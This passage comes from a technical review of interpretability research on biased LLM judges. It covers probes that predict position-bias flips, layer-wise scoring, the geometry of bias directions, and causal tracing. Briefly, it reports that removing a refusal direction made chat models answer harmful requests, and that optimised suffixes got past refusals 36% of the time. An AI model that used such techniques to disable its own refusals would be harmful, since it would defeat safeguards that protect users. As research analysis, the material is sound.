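A predictor could also work by recovering the judge's score, which the last layer's activation largely determines. Suppose clean answers get 4, 6 or 8 equally often, and a cue lowers half the scores in each group by one point, so the affected answers get 3, 5 or 7 and the others still get 4, 6 or 8. Predicting that lower scores are the unfair ones then gives an AUROC of 0.67 without any information about bias. Xu and colleagues don't include the judge's own score among their baselines.

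### Predicting whether a verdict will flip

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) studies position bias with stronger baselines. Its judges compare two answers, and a verdict flips if the judge prefers a different answer when the two swap places. Detecting a flip normally requires judging every pair twice. The researchers instead train a linear probe to predict flips from the activation just before the first verdict, and they use the second verdict only to label the examples.

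They tested four judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Each judge wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before its verdict. The combined baseline uses the confidence score, the gap between the judge's preferences for the two verdicts, the difference in length between the answers, and the judge's first choice. Every column of numbers except the first shows AUROCs.

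| Judge | Flip rate | Probe | Baseline | Probe, same choice | Baseline, same choice | Probe on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The "same choice" columns compare only pairs on which the judge made the same initial choice, because the choice alone can predict a flip. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first but picks the second one anyway, it will probably pick that answer again when it moves to first place. Under this stricter test, the probe's lead over the baseline grows to between 0.11 and 0.13.

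For the last column, the researchers trained the probes on JudgeBench and applied them unchanged to 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench. A probe that had learned only which JudgeBench subjects cause flips would probably have failed there. Random variation in the judges' output doesn't explain the flips. When the researchers repeated 100 pairs in the original order, no verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

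A simple model shows why a probe might be better than the strength of the verdict at predicting whether swapping the order of the answers will flip the verdict. Let q be the judge's preference for answer A on its merits and b the boost an answer gets from coming first. With A first, the total preference for A is q + b, and after the swap it is q − b. If q is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the preference falls from 2 to 1 and the verdict stands. If q is 0.5 and b is 1.5, it falls from 2 to −1 and the verdict flips. The first verdict is equally strong in both cases, so a probe that tells them apart must use some other information.

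That information could be separate values for quality and position, or just how similar the two answers are in quality. If they are nearly equal, q is small and even a weak boost can flip the verdict, so a probe that detected only this similarity would predict many flips, including on MT-Bench. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline doesn't cover every measure of difficulty or uncertainty. They also state that the probe's ability to predict flips doesn't show that the judge uses the information the probe reads.

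### Better judgements from inner layers

If a judge assessed quality correctly before a cue interfered, its inner layers might give better verdicts than its output. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAGER, a method that reads scores from every layer. It applies the model's final output step to each layer's activation to get a value for each possible score, then adds up the layers' values using fixed weights. It converts these totals to probabilities and returns the probability-weighted average score. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for an 8 give 7.4, while 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 5 give 6.2. An ordinary judge would return 7, the most likely score, in both cases.

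When Llama-3.1-8B judges without written reasoning, its scores have an average rank correlation of 0.33 with human scores across three benchmarks. Using the average score from the last layer alone raises this to 0.40, and LAGER raises it to 0.49. Scores from layers 20 to 30 of 32 agree best with human scores, and agreement drops after that. When the model writes out its reasoning first, LAGER's advantage over the last layer's average score shrinks to about 0.02.

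These tests use ordinary answers without added cues, so they don't show that the inner layers resist bias. Combining several layers may help simply because it averages out their errors, or because it spreads the probabilities more evenly, which gives a finer score.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to estimate the chance that a judge's verdict is correct. Probes on the middle layers worked best. On JudgeBench, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.12 for the probe and 0.19 for the confidence the judge stated in words. But the probe's AUROC for telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones was only 0.52.

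Both results are possible because a probe can be well calibrated without being able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. This judge is right on 55% of JudgeBench pairs, so a probe that always output 55% would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.5. Across seven judges, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. On RewardBench, where judges are right more often, the probes' estimates were too low and usually worse calibrated than the judges' stated confidence.

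Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) report the largest gains in *Opening LLM Judges*. They tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges agreed with human labels only 46% of the time, even with results averaged over both answer orders. A linear probe on their activations reached 85%.

Length explains much of this gain. On these pairs, always choosing the shorter answer is right 80% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 69%, still well above the 51% they got with shuffled labels. Across eight benchmarks, the probe's advantage closely followed how well length alone predicted the human label. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the label, the probe did no better than the order-averaged verdict.

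*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that small models that are weak at generating text have rich evaluative signals in their activations. A model's activations can evidently support better judgements than the model gives, at least when a probe is trained on labelled examples.

### A separate assessment or a mixed signal?

Successful probes don't establish that a biased judge represents the right answer internally but fails to output it, as a toy judge shows. Suppose its activation has two entries, a rating and a marker for a bad-reviews note, and the note lowers the rating by 2. Answers worth 6 and 4 points give (6, 0) and (4, 0) without the note, and (4, 1) and (2, 1) with it. The judge outputs the rating, which already includes the penalty.

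A probe can recover 6 and 4 in every case by adding twice the marker to the rating, even though this judge has no separate assessment of quality. In a second judge, the note could leave the rating at 6 or 4, and a later layer could subtract 2 whenever the marker is 1. Linear probes would do equally well on both judges, but setting the marker to 0 would restore the fair score only in the second.

Mukherjee and Sitaram provide some evidence that later layers don't simply override a correct verdict. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, they applied the judges' own output step to the inner layers, much as LAGER does. The resulting verdicts were wrong at every depth, and averaging over all layers gave 46% accuracy, the same as the final verdict. Only probes trained on human labels did better. The inner layers may still contain the right assessment in a form that the output step can't decode, but there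 seems to be no layer at which the judge would give the right answer.

Their interventions support the same conclusion. They found a direction for length bias in each judge and removed it from the activations. This slightly reversed the preference for longer answers but didn't change agreement with human labels. If an unbiased assessment had been competing with length, removing the bias should have let that assessment decide more verdicts, and agreement should have risen. Average agreement could hide gains on pairs where the longer answer is worse and losses on pairs where it is better, so measuring the two kinds of pairs separately would be a stronger test.

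## What separate directions do and do not show about mechanism

A bias direction summarises how activations differ between two sets of examples. A mechanism is the series of steps that leads from the cue to the verdict, including which parts of the model process the note, what they pass on, and what later layers do with it. Two bias types with different directions could still share most of these steps, and similar directions don't guarantee that they share many.

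### Separating examples in many dimensions

With enough dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways to split N points in d dimensions with a flat boundary through the origin. If the points have no special alignment, the number is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four points on a plane allow 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible splits. When N is no larger than d, every split is possible.

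Xu and colleagues trained on about 2,025 clean answers and at most as many with any one cue. Each bias type therefore has at most 4,050 examples, fewer than the 4,096 entries in one of Llama's activations. A linear classifier with unconstrained weights could separate these examples perfectly even if their labels were random. Gupta and colleagues also have fewer examples than entries, with 12,686 usable prompts for Llama and joined vectors of 131,072 entries.

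Pictures can mislead in the same way. Gupta and colleagues plot flipped and resisted examples along the direction for suggested answer, and the two groups look separate in all five models. But that direction averages over the same four datasets that the plots show. Suppose the activations were pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 entries, and there were 900 flipped and 1,750 resisted examples, roughly as on Llama. The two averages would still differ by chance, by a distance of about

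√(4,096 × (1/900 + 1/1,750)) ≈ 2.6

Noise alone would put the groups 2.6 standard deviations apart along the line between their averages, with an AUROC of about 0.97, but new examples would show no separation. The problem is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer axes. With 100 equal axes, noise alone would give an AUROC of about 0.61. The held-out AUROCs for suggested-answer bias, 0.76 to 0.88, avoid this problem and are much better evidence than the plots.

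Testing a probe on held-out data rules out chance patterns, but the probe may still rely on a real difference that is irrelevant, such as the wording of a note. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) suggests comparing the probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. If the second probe does almost as well, the first probe's success is weak evidence about what the model represents.

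A similar control for judges would use two differently worded versions of the same reviewers' note. If a classifier could separate the two versions as easily as it separates bandwagon from authority cues, its success with those cues wouldn't show that the judge treats them as different biases. This control matters more for Xu and colleagues' maps than for Gupta and colleagues' directions, because most of the cue's wording cancels out of the directions.

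### How small is a cosine of 0.07?

Llama's directions for different biases have a mean cosine of 0.07. For random vectors with 131,072 entries, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/362, so 0.07 is about 25 standard deviations above chance. The directions are therefore clearly related, but they overlap very little, since one direction accounts for only 0.5% of the other's squared length.

The random baseline is also too easy to beat, because real activations vary mostly along far fewer axes than it assumes. If they varied equally along 200 axes, a single cosine of 0.07 could easily arise by chance. An average of 0.07 over 264 pairs would still suggest some overlap, because positive and negative chance values should mostly cancel. Shuffling the flipped and resisted labels and recomputing the directions would give a more realistic baseline.

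A few large entries can also dominate a cosine. Suppose two shifts are perpendicular and have length 1 across 4,095 entries, but both have a value of 2 in the remaining entry. Their cosine is 0.8, but it would be 0 without that entry. Language model activations often have a few entries much larger than the rest. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before computing the cosines would show whether the overlap between bias types is spread across many entries or depends on a few.

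### Choosing an inner product

A model's predictions don't determine the angles between its activations. At the output step, the predictions depend only on the dot products between the activation and the token vectors, and we can change both vectors without changing their product. For example, if we replace every activation (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every token vector (c, d) with (c, d − c), the product is still ac + bd, so every token keeps its probability. But the perpendicular activation directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* states the general rule that any invertible change of coordinates leaves the predictions intact if the token vectors change to match.

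Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) dealt with this freedom by choosing an inner product that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as a word's language and gender can. They call it the causal inner product. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the causal inner product works only for two-valued concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, such as "male" and "female". It therefore doesn't cover a concept such as "most reviewers disliked this answer", which no such pair expresses.

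We could still use Park and colleagues' inner product to compare bias directions found by other methods. The version they use in practice, when applied to activations, gives more weight to the parts that change token probabilities. This could greatly change the cosine between two directions. For example, (1, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 4) have an ordinary cosine of 1/17, or about 0.06, but a weighted cosine of 1 if only the first entry affects token probabilities.

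Ordinary cosines aren't completely arbitrary, though, because the freedom to change coordinates holds exactly only at the output step. Inside the network, the model rescales each activation according to its ordinary length before a layer processes it, so ordinary lengths somewhat affect the computation. But two directions at an ordinary right angle don't necessarily have separate meanings.

Defining a concept's direction by its effects avoids the choice of inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* requires that adding the direction make the concept more probable and leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged. Subtracting one of Llama's bias directions also corrects many errors due to another bias, so by this standard the directions look much less separate than their cosines suggest.

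### Perpendicular directions can interact

Researchers have tested the link between directions and mechanisms more thoroughly for refusal, where a model declines a request, than for bias. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

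Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found other directions by optimisation. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them while having little effect on harmless requests. They then required the new direction to be perpendicular to the original one.

In Gemma 2 2B, removing either of these perpendicular directions also weakened the other in later layers. A two-entry example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds half of the first entry to the second, which gives (2, 2). If we set the first entry to 0 before that layer, the result is (0, 1), so the second entry is 1 instead of 2 even though the two axes are perpendicular.

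Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. Two directions are *representationally independent* if removing either one does not change the activation's cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They found several refusal directions that roughly meet this standard, and removing any one of them prevents more refusals than removing a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together prevented more refusals than removing the original direction, which suggests that several mechanisms contribute to refusal.

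This is stronger evidence than a low cosine, but the optimisation could find ways to disable refusal that play no part in ordinary refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text could influence one of the new directions by training meaningless suffixes to weaken it. The suffixes got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. This shows that a prompt can affect the direction, but not that ordinary harmful requests do, since the researchers optimised the suffixes for this purpose.

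A researcher could run the same test on bias types by removing a judge's bandwagon direction in a middle layer, then measuring whether a missing-citation note still moves later activations as far along the authority direction as before. If it does, and the reverse also holds, the two directions are independent in a way that cosine similarity can't establish.

### Different directions, similar effects

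In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 directions from different kinds of requests that a model should decline, or declines by mistake. These include hate speech, questions with missing information, and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and the researchers describe directions this far apart as geometrically distinct.

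Ten of the 11 directions start from the average of the same pool of harmless requests, so a cosine of 0.5 between two of them may mean only that the two kinds of request differ from each other as much as each differs from harmless ones. For example, if the averages for hate speech, missing information and harmless requests are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start at the harmless corner are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

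The researchers tested the directions on 200 prompts, chosen so that before steering, each model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. They also removed each direction and counted how many harmful requests the models no longer refused. The table gives some of the results for Qwen-7B-Chat.

| Source of the direction | Harmful refused after adding | Harmless refused after adding | Refusals stopped by removing |
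|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | 96% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Incomplete requests | 50% | 47% | 1.3% |
| Hate speech | 97% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe requests | 93% | 98% | 59.5% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 96% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | – | – | 87.1% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that adding any of the directions has essentially the same effect. One clear exception is the direction for incomplete requests, which didn't change Qwen's refusal rate when added. The other directions make Qwen refuse nearly everything, so the refusal rate can't show differences between them. The researchers also tried weaker steering and report the same trade-off, though some directions reached near-total refusal more gradually.

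Removing the directions gives very different results, with success rates from about 1% to 74%. On Gemma, removing any single direction stops at most 14% of refusals, but removing the mixed direction stops 81%. A shared component could explain both results. Suppose each direction has half of its squared length along one common axis and the rest along an axis of its own, so any two have a cosine of 0.5. Adding any of them pushes the activation equally far along the common axis, but removing one removes only half of the activation's component along that axis. The average of all 11 lies mostly along the common axis because the individual parts largely cancel, so removing it removes 92% of that component.

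In the swap test on Llama, Gupta and colleagues subtract a fixed multiple of the direction, which resembles Joad and colleagues' adding test more than their removal test. If Llama's bias directions overlap only through one common axis, a cosine of 0.07 between them means that 7% of each direction's squared length lies along that axis. Subtracting a large enough multiple of any of them could still shift the activation substantially along the axis. Removing one would take away only 7% of the activation's component there, so a removal test might make the same biases look much more separate.

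Joad and colleagues also found that the directions changed how the models refused. The direction for treating the model as human led to remarks about not being human, and the direction for incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion. A judge that outputs only a score can't show such differences. If it had to justify the score, steering along the bandwagon direction might make it mention reviewers, and the authority direction might make it criticize sources.

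Joad and colleagues looked for shared components directly with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, which is evidence of shared components, while other features were specific to a style or topic. The researchers also rebuilt each refusal direction from the top features for its category. The rebuilt directions had cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals, which they take as a sign that the directions use shared features. But they selected the features separately for each category, so a close match doesn't show sharing.

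### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can read information that has no influence on the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing grammatical properties from a language model's activations and measuring how much its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property didn't predict how much removing that property changed the predictions. A bias direction with a high AUROC may therefore affect the verdict less than one with a lower AUROC.

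A property can survive after its main direction is removed. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word vectors from which other researchers had removed a gender direction. Words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together, and a classifier could still recover the original bias. Xu and colleagues' shifts also vary along several dimensions, so subtracting one vector probably leaves some of the cue's effect in place. As an alternative, they suggest LEACE, which changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover the chosen property.

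Even if a direction is removed perfectly at one point, its effect might return, because the reviewers' note remains in the prompt and later layers can use it again. Gupta and colleagues steer only at the last token, so the activations at the cue's tokens stay intact. Joad and colleagues also cite Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay inactive until something suppresses earlier ones. If judges have similar backup features, a removal test that finds no effect would understate the direction's importance.

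### Changing the verdict by another route

Steering shows that a change along a direction is enough to alter the output, but the model may normally reach the same output in another way. Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to control scores, and leave open whether the judge normally uses them.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can go wrong in activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of an activation from one prompt's run into another's. Suppose a reviewers' note changes a judge's activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The later layers ignore the first entry and respond only to the second, which the note doesn't change.

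Now suppose we patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1. The cued activation's projection onto this direction is √2 and the clean one's is 0. Copying the cued value into the clean run therefore changes the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the score changes because the second entry is now 1. This direction combines an entry that only records the note with one that only affects the score, so it could be mistaken for the part of the activation that carries the note's influence.

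Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because reasonable explanations of a model's behaviour can also meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to that team's methods for training and evaluating directions. The dispute is about what counts as an illusion. An intervention can still succeed through a pathway that the cue itself doesn't use, as in the toy case.

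How much this affects bias directions depends on the estimator. In the toy case, the mean difference between cued and clean activations is (2, 0), which correctly leaves out the second entry. Estimators that fit a boundary are affected more, because they give extra weight to axes with little variation. Suppose the note shifts the second entry by 0.02, and the two entries have variances of 4 and 0.01. The linear discriminant is then (2/4, 0.02/0.01) = (0.5, 2), which points mostly along the entry that the note barely changes. Xu and colleagues limit this effect by regularising their classifiers, but the risk is a reason to prefer their mean and median directions for questions about mechanism.

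Mean differences have a different weakness because they include parts the behaviour doesn't need. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the mean-difference direction for refusal with their optimised one in seven models. Removing either direction lowered TruthfulQA scores, but the drop was smaller for the optimised direction in every model, and about 40% smaller on average. If mean-difference directions for bias also contain such parts, the cosine between two of them partly measures overlap unrelated to the verdict.

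### Close to the output

The steering results raised the possibility that a late bias direction only represents the score the judge is about to give. At the last layer, the judge's choice among the scores from 1 to 10 depends on the differences between the vectors of the ten score tokens, which span at most nine dimensions. Apart from its effect on the final rescaling, the rest of the 4,096-dimensional activation does not influence which score is most likely.

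A random vector has on average 9/4,096 of its squared length in those nine dimensions, or about 5% of its length, so it will barely change the score, whatever the bias direction represents. Xu and colleagues recognise this limit of their random-direction test and address it with the swap test. They argue that if every bias direction were simply the direction that lowers scores, swapped directions would work as well as the original, but the swapped directions work less well.

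The argument assumes there is only one such direction. With nine dimensions, one bias direction could favour a score of 3 and another a score of 5. Swapping them would change the result even if neither contained any information about reviewers or citations. Xu and colleagues report the swap test at layer 31. This is the last layer, so any difference in effect between bias types must come from how their directions change these ten probabilities.

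Averaged over estimators, the shift in scores stays between 0.4 and 0.7 points through the middle layers. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias signal is spread over many layers. At layer 31, the shift jumps for the strongest biases, reaching 1.75 points for bandwagon bias, as we would expect if last-layer directions point towards particular score tokens.

They also argue that the bias shift isn't a general "low-quality" direction, because it lies off the axes along which activations vary most. But a direction for quality needn't be one of those axes, since the answers also differ in subject, length and wording. A more direct check would be to remove the nine score dimensions from each bias direction and repeat the cosine comparisons and swaps in earlier layers. If the bias types still differed, the score the model is about to output could explain less of the difference.

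### One token and no written reasoning

What researchers find depends partly on where they read the activations. Activations at the tokens of a reviewers' note should be easy to tell from those at a citation note, because the model has just read about reviewers. At the last token, the model is about to answer, and cues that lead to the same answer may produce similar activations. Joad and colleagues raise this point about their refusal features, which they read just before the reply. Earlier positions might separate features that respond to the request from features that prepare the refusal.

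Both central studies take their directions from the last token, mostly in models that answer immediately. Gupta and colleagues also ran a pilot with written reasoning. They report that the directions were much weaker there and largely unrelated to those from immediate answers, but they give no figures.

A weaker direction needn't mean a weaker bias. If the cue influences the model's reasoning, the text before the answer may already identify the cued option as correct. At the last token, the model then only has to copy that conclusion, whether it came from the cue or from an unrelated mistake. The traces of the bias would lie in earlier tokens, so a test at the sentence where the reasoning first favours the cued option would be more informative than one at the end.

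Written reasoning doesn't reliably remove bias in judges. Xu and colleagues measured the average penalty from negative cues for GPT-4.1 under four prompts. The penalty was 0.855 points with reasoning and 0.745 without it under the ordinary prompt, and 0.350 with reasoning and 0.360 without it under the strict prompt. The penalty is similar with and without reasoning, but the evidence about directions covers only one of these settings.

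### Tracing a cue to the verdict

To establish a mechanism, researchers would have to trace the cue's influence through the model. Xu and colleagues name two suitable methods, causal mediation and path patching, and leave both for future work.

Mediation measures how much of a cue's effect passes through a particular part of the model. Suppose a judge gives an answer 6 points when a note reports 96% approval and 4 when it reports 19%. The researcher runs the 19% version again, but replaces the activation's projection onto the bandwagon direction with its value from the 96% version. If the score rises to 5.5, the projection accounts for 1.5 points of the 2-point difference. This replacement changes the activation only by as much as the notes do, unlike steering at a strength of 75.

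Xu and colleagues' positive and negative bandwagon notes suit this test because they are similar short sentences, so the two prompts are closely matched. Llama's average score differs by 1.10 points between them. Comparing prompts with and without a note would be harder, because adding a note shifts every token after it.

Testing mediation through a single direction can still produce the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. Path patching narrows the possible explanations by changing only what one part of the model receives from another. A researcher could look for attention heads that carry information from the note to the last token, then replace only their contribution to a particular later layer. If this restores the score, and replacing other connections doesn't, the researcher has found part of the route. The finding would then need testing on new questions and differently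 worded notes.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) begins to explain the mechanism of sycophancy. It uses activation patching and readings of each layer's preferred answer to study how a user's opinion changes a model's response. It describes two stages: a shift in the preferred answer in late layers and a deeper divergence in the model's representations. The study covers user opinions, so it can't show whether majority opinions or missing citations affect responses through the same mechanism.

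Comparing routes would test for separate mechanisms better than comparing directions. Different heads may well respond to a percentage and a missing citation simply because the notes contain different words. Where their effects combine matters more. If they combine in a middle layer, in something like a general doubt about the answer, one repair there could reduce both biases. If they combine only in the probabilities of the score tokens, each bias needs its own repair. Joad and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Sun (2026) that divides refusal into detecting harm and carrying out the refusal. A judge might likewise detect bad reviews and missing citations separately but lower the score through the same process.
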